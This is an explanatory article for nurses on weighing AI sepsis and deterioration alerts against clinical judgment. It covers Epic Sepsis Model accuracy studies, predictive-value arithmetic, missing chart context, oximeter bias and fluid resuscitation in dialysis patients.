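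In *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) examined 4,634 rapid response calls at a private hospital in São Paulo. A nurse's worry was the only reason for 1,263 of the calls (27%), and 40% of these patients went to intensive care, compared with 50% when abnormal vital signs or reduced alertness were the only reason. The researchers suggest that worried nurses call early enough to prevent some transfers, but patients with normal vital signs may have been less sick. Either way, a team that waited for vital signs to change before acting on nurses' worry would have delayed care for hundreds of people who needed intensive care.

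*Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale* (Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2024) compared nurses' intuition with a standard warning score, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), at a Belgian hospital. The nurses' scale has nine items that a nurse can judge by looking at and talking to the patient, such as restlessness, altered skin color, a staring gaze or a change in behavior. Within 24 hours, 10 of the 313 patients died, had an emergency resuscitation call or went unexpectedly to intensive care. The nurses' scale flagged nine of these 10 patients, while NEWS flagged three. The nurses' scale flagged more patients overall (31 against 11), but about the same share of its warnings were correct (29% against 27%).

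With only 10 events, a single patient changes the sensitivity by 10 percentage points. NEWS also performed unusually badly in this study. *Predicting patient deterioration with physiological data using AI*, the protocol for a systematic review, cites a recent study in which the updated version of the score detected 72% of similar events. The Belgian result is encouraging for nurses, but it doesn't establish that they detect three times as many emergencies as a warning score.

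### When the nurse is not worried

These studies mostly measure what happens when a nurse is worried. They support a nurse who wants more help for a patient than the software recommends, and hospitals already accept this principle. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, note that early warning systems often include worry as a reason to escalate care when other signs don't indicate deterioration. According to Haegdorens and colleagues, the NEWS guideline says a professional's concern should always override the score if they think the patient needs escalation.

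Beebe was in the opposite position, because the software raised the alarm and she was not worried. There is far less evidence on how often nurses are right in that situation. In the Belgian study, only one of the 282 patients whom the nurses' scale did not flag had a serious event, but this is only mildly reassuring because 97% of all the patients had none. Just seven patients had a high NEWS but a low score on the nurses' scale. At most one of them had a serious event, but seven is too few to show whether it is safe to trust the nurse over the score.

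Experience also matters. At the Mayo Clinic, reviewers confirmed 68% of the episodes identified by nurses in their first year and 79% of those identified by more experienced nurses, a difference that was barely statistically significant. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills*, a systematic review, found that senior nurses often recognized deterioration through intuition, while novices relied mainly on physiological signs. Knowing the patient is therefore a stronger reason to doubt an alert for a nurse who has cared for the patient for three days than for a new graduate an hour into their first shift with the patient.

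Nurses also miss deterioration, and patients on general wards can decline for a long time unnoticed. Sometimes nurses notice but don't call. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate*, a synthesis of interview studies and similar research, links this reluctance to fear of criticism for an "incorrect" call, which is worse among less experienced staff. The title of Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues' (2025) study of nurses' experiences of calling rapid response teams in Canada, *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, suggests the same fear. An alert can help a nurse in this position, who can say "the system has flagged my patient, and I'm worried too" instead of relying on reputation alone.

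### Rejecting good advice

People sometimes reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgment, particularly after seeing the machine make a mistake. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. A nurse who has watched an alert fail many times may have good reason to distrust it but still misjudge the patient it has just flagged.

Evidence also suggests that ignoring either the nurse or the software wastes information. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, used records from 63,285 intensive care admissions to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. The Modified Early Warning Score had a positive predictive value of 12%, compared with 19% for a model that used only how often nurses recorded observations (the idea behind CONCERN) and 26% for a model that used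 both kinds of data. The comparison favors the combined model somewhat, because the researchers trained it on the data but applied the warning score with a fixed cutoff. Even the combined model caught only 28% of the patients who died or had a cardiac arrest.

Nogueira and Gleason present the story of Maria, a home health nurse, as an example of a machine getting it wrong, but it could equally be an example of algorithm aversion. A remote monitoring system flagged one of her heart failure patients as high-risk because his weight was up three pounds and his blood pressure had risen. Maria rushed over and found him laughing with his grandson after a weekend of homemade dumplings. She concluded that the weight gain was temporary and that happiness and excitement had raised his blood pressure. She admits that after three false alarms in a month, she has started to delay her response to alerts.

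Sudden weight gain is a standard warning sign in heart failure because it can mean the body is retaining fluid. Maria also knew that this patient sometimes skipped an afternoon medication because it made him need the bathroom, which suggests it was a diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid. A salty meal and a few missed doses could explain both readings. He may have been well that morning, as Maria thought, but his good mood could not rule out fluid retention. She would have needed to check his ankles and breathing, and ask whether he had taken his pills.

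## How often an alert is right

Three false alarms in a month made Maria slow to respond, but they don't by themselves show that a tool is faulty. Any tool that screens for an uncommon condition will produce false alerts, and the most widely used sepsis model produces several for every true one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what staff do when an alert fires and how many sick patients the tool finds.

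In February 2026, Wong and colleagues published the broadest test so far of version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model. It covered 227,091 emergency department visits and hospital stays at four US health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), six Emory hospitals in Georgia, and MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. Each system had retrained the model on its own patients' records before turning it on. Patients met the study's criteria for sepsis in 7,401 of these visits and stays (3.3%).

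The researchers' main measure of accuracy was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis above a randomly chosen patient who didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Version 2 scored between 0.82 and 0.92. Nurses' worry reached 0.92 on the same measure at the Mayo Clinic, though for a different outcome.

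The AUROC doesn't depend on where a hospital sets its alert threshold. To measure how the alerts would perform, the researchers found the threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases at each health system.

| Health system | Threshold score | AUROC | Encounters with sepsis | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| OHSU | 29 | 0.85 | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
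| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

At best, about one flagged patient in four had sepsis or went on to develop it. Michigan would need an alert threshold of 14 to catch the same share of cases that Emory caught at 37. Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25 would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. At Emory it would catch more than 60%, but would also produce extra false alerts.

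Part of the difference may come from where sepsis begins. The researchers suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in the hospital. The second kind is harder to predict, and it is the kind a ward nurse mostly sees. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan.

### A thousand encounters at Michigan

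By the Michigan figures, about 41 patients in 1,000 encounters have sepsis. With a sensitivity of 60%, the tool flags 25 of them and misses 16. With a specificity of 83%, it also flags 17% of the 959 patients without sepsis, or 163 people. In total it flags 188 patients and is right about 25 of them (13%).

The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

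Prevalence here is the share of all patients who have or develop the condition. For Michigan, this gives 0.0246 ÷ (0.0246 + 0.1630), which is again 13%.

The same tool's AUROC of 0.82 looks much better than 13% because the AUROC compares one patient with sepsis against one without. At Michigan, there were about 23 patients without sepsis for every patient with it.

If 10 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the tool would flag 6 of them along with 168 others, so only about 3% of its flags would be right. If 200 in 1,000 had sepsis, it would flag 120 of them and 136 others, and nearly half its flags would be right. In the real results, OHSU's specificity was lower than MetroHealth's, but a larger share of its flags were right because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

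However, sensitivity and specificity usually differ between groups of patients. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 at three Boston-area hospitals with a threshold of 25 and without local retraining. Only 14% of flags were right in patients over 69, compared with 23% in those under 34. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group (7.0% against 0.7%), which would have made flags right more often there if sensitivity and specificity had been the same in both groups. But specificity was only 68% in the older group, compared with 99% in the younger, probably because older patients have more abnormal results for other reasons. The tool would flag roughly one in three patients over 69.

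A 13% chance of sepsis is too low for a diagnosis, but it is about three times the average patient's risk at Michigan. There, 7.2% of the patients with sepsis died in the hospital, compared with 0.3% of the others. A flag is therefore a good reason to go and look at the patient, but it is not enough reason on its own to give a treatment that could harm any of the 163 patients who don't have sepsis. Some of those 163 may still be seriously ill with something else.

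### Patients without an alert

Vendors and hospitals may also quote a negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who don't have the condition. At Michigan it was 98%, but about 96% of all the patients didn't have sepsis. Among the 1,000 encounters, the tool leaves 812 patients unflagged, and 16 of them develop sepsis. The absence of an alert roughly halves a patient's risk, from 4% to 2%. It doesn't mean that the patient is well, and new confusion or mottled skin is much stronger evidence than the missing alert.

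The figure of 16 missed cases also leaves some patients out. Epic advises hospitals to disregard early scores from patients without a blood count, so the researchers excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour before a count was available. This removed 30% of the sepsis patients at Michigan, whom emergency department staff had to recognize without help from the score. With them included, about 59 of every 1,000 encounters involved sepsis, and the tool gave a usable early warning for 25 of those, or 42%.

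A missing alert is also weak evidence against sepsis in young adults. In the Boston-area study, the tool detected only 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34, though that figure is uncertain because there were just 54 such cases. A nurse caring for a feverish 25-year-old shouldn't be much reassured by the lack of an alert.

### Why the next few hours look worse

These figures are calculated over a whole encounter, so an alert counts as right even if the patient's score crosses the threshold on Monday and sepsis begins on Thursday. A nurse who gets the alert at 2 a.m. is more likely to want to know whether sepsis will begin before the shift ends.

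Wong and colleagues also checked whether sepsis followed within four hours of each 15-minute score above the threshold. It did for only 2% to 4% of these scores. To find one such score, staff would have had to evaluate 24 high scores at Emory and 69 at Michigan. The number was between 21 and 35 when counting sepsis within 12 hours, and between 4 and 8 when counting sepsis at any time during the rest of the hospital stay.

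Sepsis that begins within a particular four-hour period is much rarer than sepsis at any time during a stay, so the positive predictive value falls for the same reason as in the 1,000-patient example. Repeated scoring lowers it further. Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold 12 hours before sepsis begins and stays there. The software calculates 48 high scores in that time. The last 16 count as right and the first 32 as wrong, although a nurse who went to the bedside after the first would have had 12 hours' warning. The 69 evaluations at Michigan are of scores, many from the same patients, so they don't represent separate visits to 69 patients.

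Tuttle and colleagues measured the accuracy of sepsis alerts in two ways, using the same 31,951 hospitalizations. When they judged each stay as a whole, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were about six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

They argue that the first method makes the model look more accurate than it is. For patients with sepsis, it used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored any false alerts earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis also had less time to set off a false alert, because half of them left within about five hours, while the typical patient with sepsis stayed nearly a week. But the gap may not be this large everywhere. At Mass General Brigham, which had retrained the model on its own patients, Dutta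 and colleagues found a much smaller drop, from 0.89 by encounter to 0.84 when they judged each score over the next eight hours.

The measured accuracy of other sepsis models depends just as much on the evaluation method. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) applied one model to 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. Its AUROC was 0.67 when they judged it continuously over a six-hour horizon, but 0.61 when they took a single prediction at a fixed time before onset. They also note that a patient who stays longer gets more scores, and so is more likely to get a high one by chance. Two published accuracy figures for the same tool can therefore differ without either being wrong, and a figure is hard to interpret without the period it was measured over.

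### What counts as sepsis

No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so researchers must choose a definition before they can count an alert as right or wrong. Dutta and colleagues compared three definitions using 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham. Sepsis-3, the research definition used to train the model, was met in 2.9% of encounters. The definition behind Medicare's quality measure, SEP-1, relies on an older set of signs of inflammation together with organ dysfunction, and was met in 1.2%. The Adult Sepsis Event definition, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed for surveillance, requires sustained antibiotic treatment as well as organ dysfunction, and was met in 2.0%.

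At thresholds that balanced sensitivity and specificity, 11.4% of flags were right by the Sepsis-3 definition, 6.8% by the Medicare definition and 5.9% by the CDC definition. Yet the AUROC was highest for the Medicare definition, at 0.94. The model was very good at ranking patients who met that definition above those who didn't, but so few patients met it that most flags were still wrong.

The definitions can classify the same patient differently. Suppose a physician starts antibiotics for suspected sepsis, then finds another explanation and stops them after two days. That patient's alert could count as right under Sepsis-3 and as false under the CDC definition. A report that a tool is "20% accurate" at finding sepsis may therefore partly reflect how often physicians suspect it.

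Dutta and colleagues also looked for a score high enough to make an alert more likely right than wrong, but positive predictive value never rose above 50%, even at scores that few patients reached.

### Whether the alert comes before the staff notice

An accurate alert isn't much use if the team has already drawn cultures and started antibiotics. This was a serious weakness of version 1 of the Epic model. Its inputs included antibiotics, which patients usually receive because somebody already suspects an infection.

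*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the best-known test of version 1, covered 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The alert fired for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified 183 who hadn't received antibiotics in time. The AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, but said its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients or hospitals.

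University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of about 77,000 adults that measured how accuracy depended on when the scores were taken. Using scores from the whole stay, version 1 ranked patients with sepsis above the others 87% of the time. This fell to 62% with only the scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria, and to 53%, hardly better than guessing, with only those from before anyone ordered a blood culture. If a score rises because a physician has ordered cultures, the team learns nothing new from it.

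Version 2 does much better on this test. When Wong and colleagues moved the cutoff back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC dropped only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When the model flagged patients before these orders, the median lead was 1.4 hours at Emory and 7.1 hours at Michigan. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 didn't fall when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the orders for cultures and intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order.

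An alert that comes several hours before a physician's order may still come after the nurse has become worried, because the order records only when somebody acted. The median lead also includes only patients whom the model flagged before the staff recognized them. The alerts were live at Wong's four health systems, so some of the orders there may have been responses to the alert.

Mass General Brigham avoided this last problem because its staff couldn't see the scores. At a very low threshold of 9, which would have flagged 21% of all encounters, correct flags came a median of 3.4 hours before sepsis onset, and a quarter came less than an hour before. Tuttle and colleagues, whose hospitals also hid the scores, found a median of two hours at a threshold of 25. A nurse usually has time to assess the patient before treatment, but not enough time to leave the alert until the next round.

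Wong and colleagues also ran both versions on the same patients. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of version 1's flags were right, compared with 13% to 26% of version 2's. More than 100 organizations still used version 1 in August 2025. Nurses there had good reason to expect more false alerts, and to check whether a colleague's order had come before the alert.

Even a weak model may do some good if it makes staff more attentive to sepsis. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in the hospital fell by 44% after it introduced an alert based on Epic's model. They caution that the hospital identified sepsis patients from billing codes, and that greater awareness may have led it to count milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if care did not improve.

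### What happens when a hospital mutes repeat alerts

A patient whose score stays above the threshold could set off an alert every 15 minutes, so hospitals commonly mute the repeats. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced alerts for eight hours after each one. The rule substantially reduced alerts at all four health systems, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. Muting means fewer interruptions for the nurse, but it doesn't make the first alert more accurate.

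Muting the tool after an alert can also hide a later alert that matters. When Tuttle and colleagues added an eight-hour mute to their hour-by-hour analysis, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think this happened because patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off false alerts early on, which then silence the tool when a warning would be most useful.

A man might arrive at 2 p.m. in severe pain, with a racing pulse, and trigger an alert at 2:30. The nurse examines him, finds no sign of infection and gets his pain treated. At 8 p.m. his blood pressure starts to fall and his score climbs again, but no alert can reach anyone until 10:30.

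The simulation used the model without local retraining, and it didn't include anyone who, like this nurse, had been to the bedside and might watch the patient more closely afterward. But the danger still exists wherever staff assume that a patient who sets off no further alerts has settled. After judging an alert to be false, a nurse needs to know how long the mute lasts and check the patient again before it ends, since the software won't provide a reminder.

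### Questions to ask about any tool

A nurse can ask about a tool's accuracy when the hospital introduces it, or on joining a unit that already uses it, because there is no time to check while a patient's blood pressure is falling. The sepsis coordinator or the clinical informatics team is a sensible place to start, but the nurse may need to ask others too. Three-quarters of hospitals said that several groups shared responsibility for evaluating their predictive AI, according to ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology office.

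The nurse should check what the alert predicts. A sepsis score and a general deterioration score can look alike on a patient list, but only the sepsis score gives a particular reason to suspect infection. For a sepsis tool, the nurse should also ask which definition of sepsis the hospital used to test it.

Whether an alert was right depends on the period the prediction covers. If the tool predicts sepsis at any time during the stay, a normal examination now doesn't prove the alert false, because the patient may become ill tomorrow. If it predicts sepsis only within the next four hours, the alert was probably false if the patient still looks well at the end of the shift.

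A nurse should check an alert's threshold together with the share of cases it catches and the share of its flags that are right, because the threshold means little alone. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, give an example from the Yale New Haven hospitals. Lowering the Deterioration Index cutoff from 54 to 41 raised the share of cases caught from 24% to 50%, but cut the share of correct flags from 14% to 6%. A nurse who knows that the hospital chose the lower cutoff on purpose may be less inclined to treat every false alert as a malfunction.

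**How has it performed in this hospital?** A tool's accuracy elsewhere is a weak guide to its accuracy here. The model that Do and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.84 on data from the US source it was trained on but 0.67 in Berlin, though the two sources also identified infections differently, which may explain some of the drop. Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of Epic's tools. Five tools had been tested in more than one study, and the performance of each varied widely between sites. They advise hospitals to run a tool silently on their own patients before showing its alerts to staff, and to keep monitoring it afterward. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that most of these studies concerned first-generation models and that the company also recommends local validation.

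A hospital may not have checked a particular alert's accuracy. Healthcare Dive reports that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had evaluated it for accuracy, but ASTP found that fewer had done so for all or most of their models. In an earlier survey, also covered by Healthcare Dive, only 61% had tested accuracy on their own patients' data. If nobody can tell a nurse how often the alert is right on the unit, that is worth reporting to whoever is responsible for the tool.

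**How has it performed on patients like this one?** A hospital-wide average can hide large differences between groups of patients. At Mass General Brigham, version 2's AUROC over the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone has abnormal results. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of version 1 at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. This gives some support to Melissa Beebe's doubts about an alert for a patient with leukemia, although a comparison of hospitals can't show that the model was wrong about him.

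For some patients, there may be no useful estimate of how often an alert is right. The Mass General Brigham study included 1,397 obstetric admissions, but only one of those patients developed sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition, so a nurse on a maternity unit can't learn from it how far to trust an alert, or the lack of one.

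## What the tool may not know about the patient

A nurse can check the information behind an alert even when no accuracy figure fits the patient, as on a maternity unit. The score comes from the chart, which can be incomplete, out of date or wrong. Missing context can cause a false alert, but it can also keep a score too low to trigger a needed alert, so the same checks matter for patients who have no alert.

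The chart usually contains the least information early in the stay. At all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, alerts were most frequent just after admission, when staff may not yet have entered the patient's home medicines or usual blood pressure.

### What nobody records

Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models mostly analyze electronic records, which leave out how patients answer questions and how they walk. Melissa Beebe said in the same article that how a patient's skin looks or feels sometimes worries her. A flowsheet may have a box for skin color or alertness, but the last entry could be six hours old. It probably has no option for a man who answers every question correctly but much more slowly than he did at breakfast.

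The bedside check takes a minute or two. From the doorway, the nurse can see how hard the patient is working to breathe and whether they look up. An open question, such as what the patient has done since breakfast, works better than "Are you OK?", because very sick people often say yes. The nurse can feel the patient's hands, then press a fingertip until it turns pale and count the seconds until the color returns (the capillary refill time). More than about three seconds suggests poor circulation, although a cold room can also slow the refill.

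Relatives often know the patient's normal state better than anyone on the unit. Suppose an alert fires for an 80-year-old woman with dementia whose chart has listed her as confused since admission. Her daughter says she normally hums and recognizes visitors, but today she slept through lunch and didn't react to her grandson. "Confused" describes both her usual state and her state today, so the chart doesn't show the change her daughter noticed. Her new drowsiness calls for an urgent review, whatever the tool's score.

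These signs can also change the treatment. In *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international guideline for adults with sepsis, Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) advise clinicians to identify unstable shock by physical examination, looking for signs such as mottled or ashen skin and an altered mental state. A patient in unstable shock may need a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels, at the same time as fluids. For other patients with low blood pressure from sepsis, the panel suggests giving fluids first and adding a vasopressor if the pressure stays low.

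### Wrong, late and missing data

A single wrong reading can set off an alert. If the software lists the readings that raised the score, the nurse can see when someone entered them and measure any doubtful one again by hand. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 nurses in Shanghai for *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses*. One nurse described repeating the measurement by hand whenever the central monitoring system reported an abnormal value. Nurses there also had trouble with handheld devices that lost their signal or data, so a reading that a nurse remembers charting may never have reached the record. The interviews don't show how often a repeat measurement uncovers an error, but taking one requires little effort.

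Suppose an alert is based on a recorded breathing rate of 41. The nurse counts for a full minute and gets 14, so somebody probably reversed the digits. If the patient looks well and the other readings are normal, the nurse can correct the entry and check the next score. If the count is 32, the entry was still wrong, but the patient needs help quickly.

Laboratory results describe the patient at the time of the blood draw. A high lactate reported at 7:30 from a 6:00 sample can't show whether fluids started at 6:30 have worked. Vital signs can be late too. If a nurse enters the 2 a.m. readings at 5 a.m., the alert may concern a problem that has passed or one that has been getting worse for three hours, and only a new set of readings can show which. Blank fields can also mislead, as when no one records that a patient is on oxygen and the software assumes room air.

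Loose sensors produce readings that look normal on a screen. A monitor may count a tremor as heartbeats, and a probe on a cold finger may give a falsely low oxygen level. The nurse can feel the pulse at the wrist, compare it with the monitor, then warm the hand or move the probe. If the probe still gets no signal, the cause may be poor circulation, and the nurse should assume the problem is with the patient, not the probe, until someone shows otherwise.

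A result recorded under the wrong patient's name affects two people. Suppose the laboratory reports a lactate of 4.6 for the woman in bed 8, but the blood came from the man in bed 9. Comparing her wristband with the sample label would reveal the mistake. Her alert may have no basis, and his dangerously high lactate has not triggered an alert. The nurse should go to him at once, tell the physician and ask for repeat samples from both patients.

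### Usual values, conditions and drugs

A systolic blood pressure of 104 is unremarkable in many adults but may mean shock in a man whose clinic readings run around 165. Prescott and colleagues include a systolic pressure "markedly below known baseline" among the signs that sepsis may be depriving the tissues of blood, alongside the familiar cutoff of 90. The opposite mistake is to treat a small woman for shock because her pressure is 92, when that is her usual pressure and she is alert, warm and passing urine normally. Old clinic readings, readings from earlier in the stay and the patient's own account can all supply a baseline.

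Some conditions and drugs also change what the usual signs mean.

| Context | How it can mislead | What to check | Finding that calls for urgent help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cancer | The white cell count may be abnormal without infection, or unable to rise in response to one | Temperature, recent chemotherapy, neutrophil count, intravenous line sites | Fever with a low neutrophil count, even if the patient looks well |
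| Chronic lung disease | Low oxygen readings and fast breathing may be normal for the patient | Usual oxygen level, home oxygen, ability to speak in full sentences | A need for more oxygen than usual, or new drowsiness |
| Beta blocker | The drug slows the heart, so the pulse may stay "normal" in sepsis or bleeding | Usual resting pulse, last dose, blood pressure, skin | Low blood pressure or cold, clammy skin, whatever the pulse |
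| Pregnancy or recent birth | A faster pulse and a higher white cell count can be healthy | Stage of pregnancy, bleeding, abdominal pain, the unit's obstetric warning limits | Readings outside the obstetric limits, heavy bleeding or new confusion |
| Recent surgery | The operation itself can raise temperature, pulse and white cell count | Trend since surgery, wound, drains, abdomen | A pulse that rises again after settling, fresh blood in a drain or a rigid abdomen |

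The resting pulse of a man on a beta blocker might rise from 56 to 88. A simple points system could treat both numbers as normal and give him no points for either, but his heart is beating more than 50% faster than usual. This is a reason to examine him even without an alert.

Hospitals already apply different rules to some of these groups. Medicare's sepsis measure has separate limits for patients from 20 weeks of pregnancy through the third day after delivery (Quality Reporting Center, 2023). For them, a pulse counts as fast above 110 instead of 90, and breathing above 24 instead of 20. A fixed-rule alert with the general limits would therefore count two abnormal signs in a healthy pregnant woman with a pulse of 100 and a breathing rate of 22.

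A learned model may already account for some of this. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model uses diagnoses and medication, so its score may reflect the effect of beta blockers on the pulse. But a nurse can't tell from the score how much weight the model gave the drug, and no model can account for tablets the patient takes at home if nobody has entered them. Unusual combinations are a particular worry. One nurse interviewed by Chen and colleagues rejected an AI triage result for a patient with several illnesses and assigned the priority herself. The study doesn't report what happened to the patient, so it's unclear whether she was right.

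### Treatment already under way and the patient's goals

An alert may recommend treatment the patient has already had, because ambulance crews and emergency departments sometimes start treatment before the ward's record is updated. To avoid giving a dose twice, the nurse should check the medication record and ask whoever handed the patient over. Earlier antibiotics also affect how to interpret blood cultures. Prescott and colleagues cite a study of 325 emergency patients in which 31% of cultures taken before antibiotics were positive, compared with 19% of those taken about 70 minutes after the first dose. A negative culture is therefore less reassuring if it was taken after antibiotics.

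An alert can still matter after treatment has started. Suppose a man has had antibiotics for pneumonia since yesterday and an alert fires this afternoon. The nurse may assume it refers to the known infection, but if he is more breathless than this morning and his blood pressure has dropped, the treatment may be failing or he may have a second problem. Prescott and colleagues note that a patient who deteriorates during treatment may need broader antibiotics. The nurse should tell the physician that the patient is worse despite treatment, which is more useful than reporting another sepsis alert.

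The patient's goals can change the response even when the alert is right. A woman who has chosen comfort care may not want cultures, a fluid bolus or intensive care, but she may urgently need relief from breathlessness or fever. The nurse should check the current orders and any advance directive, and ask the patient or the person who speaks for her. If the record clearly documents comfort care, the call to the physician should be about her symptoms. If nobody has discussed her goals, or the family disagrees with the record, the nurse should tell the physician at once, because the team shouldn't withhold treatment based on a guess about what she wants.

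A do-not-resuscitate order covers only what staff do if the patient's heart or breathing stops. A patient who has one may still want antibiotics, fluids and even intensive care. A nurse who treats the order as a reason to ignore an alert could deny the patient care they would have accepted.

### Sensors and models that work less well for some patients

A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger or earlobe and estimates the blood's oxygen saturation from the light that gets through. The online version of the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) warns that oximeter readings are less accurate in patients with darker skin or in shock, and when the saturation is below 90% or above 97%. With darker skin, the usual danger is a reading that is too high.

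An oximeter reading that is too high is hard to catch because it makes the patient look healthier. If the true saturation is 87% but the oximeter reads 93%, a model that uses the reading may produce a lower score and no alert. If a patient with dark skin is also in shock, both factors can make the reading unreliable when accuracy is especially important.

The nurse should compare the oximeter reading with the patient's condition. A man with a reading of 95% who can't finish a sentence, is using his neck muscles to breathe and has become restless needs an urgent review. The nurse should also ask whether he needs an arterial blood gas, which measures oxygen in a blood sample. The guideline describes this test as the gold standard but accepts either oximetry or a blood gas alongside a physical examination, so a nurse needn't request a blood gas for every patient with dark skin. Mottling and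 blueness are also harder to see on darker skin. The lips, gums and tongue are better places to look for blueness, and cool hands or a slow capillary refill may reveal poor circulation when skin color doesn't.

There is less evidence of racial bias in the sepsis model itself. Wong and colleagues checked version 2's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity at each health system. Performance mostly tracked how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no major deviation suggesting that any of these characteristics made the model perform better or worse.

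This is reassuring, but some of the groups were small. Only 30 Asian patients at MetroHealth and 32 at Michigan had sepsis, too few to detect a modest difference. The audit also used the AUROC, which doesn't show how many patients in each group an alert threshold would flag or miss. And the study counted sepsis only in patients who received cultures and antibiotics, so it couldn't show whether clinicians tended to overlook sepsis in a particular group. A model trained on such records could miss the same cases.

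A patient's age can greatly affect how accurate a fixed alert threshold is. Tuttle and colleagues found false flags in older patients and missed cases in young adults. For an older patient, the nurse should look for what has changed, since long-standing abnormal results may have produced the score. If a younger patient looks ill, the nurse should call the physician even if the score is low.

### When the risk is real but the treatment is unsuitable

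In the cases so far, missing context mostly affects the risk estimate. For a dialysis patient, as in Adam Hart's dispute with his charge nurse, the doubt may instead be about the treatment.

Prescott and colleagues suggest giving at least 30 milliliters of intravenous fluid per kilogram of body weight within three hours, which is 2.1 liters for a 70-kilogram patient. This applies to patients with septic shock or signs that sepsis has reduced the blood supply to the tissues, such as low blood pressure or a raised lactate, not to everyone with a sepsis alert. The panel made the recommendation conditional, based on low-certainty evidence, and advised clinicians to consider the individual patient and reassess often. It also cautioned that conditional recommendations are less suitable for rigid enforcement. A European guideline that the panel cites suggests 30 milliliters per kilogram as a maximum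 rather than a minimum.

Hart had reason to worry about fluid in the lungs, because someone who passes no urine can't get rid of the extra fluid until the next dialysis session. According to Yaxley, Lesser and Campbell (2025) in *Care of the chronic dialysis patient in the intensive care unit*, standard dialysis can generally remove at most about a liter an hour, so removing 2.1 liters would take at least two hours.

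However, most studies have not found that the standard first volume of fluid harms these patients. *Fluid Resuscitation and Sepsis Management in Patients With Chronic Kidney Disease* (Haley, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 29 articles and found that patients with kidney disease generally received less fluid than others, but those who received the standard volume did not die more often, spend longer on a ventilator or stay longer in the hospital. *The Physiology, Pathophysiology, and Clinical Implications of Fluid Resuscitation* reports similar findings for kidney failure and heart failure, and attributes them to sepsis widening the blood vessels, which makes room for extra fluid even in a patient who normally has too much.

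Giving too little fluid may also be dangerous. Prescott and colleagues cite a retrospective study in which patients, including those with end-stage kidney disease, were more likely to die in the hospital if they didn't receive 30 milliliters per kilogram within three hours. Physicians may have given less to patients who already looked overloaded or close to death, so the smaller volume may not explain all of the difference. Most of the studies that found no harm from the full volume have the same problem, because clinicians chose who got it and may have picked the patients most likely to tolerate it.

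*Fluid Resuscitation Dilemma in End-stage Renal Disease Patients Presenting with Sepsis* (2024) pooled ten studies with 1,184 patients. The odds of death were 23% higher with the guideline fluid volume than with a more cautious approach, but the plausible range ran from 8% lower to 65% higher. The estimate for needing a breathing tube was 91% higher, but it was based on only 304 patients and its range also included no difference. These results are too uncertain to establish or rule out harm from the guideline volume.

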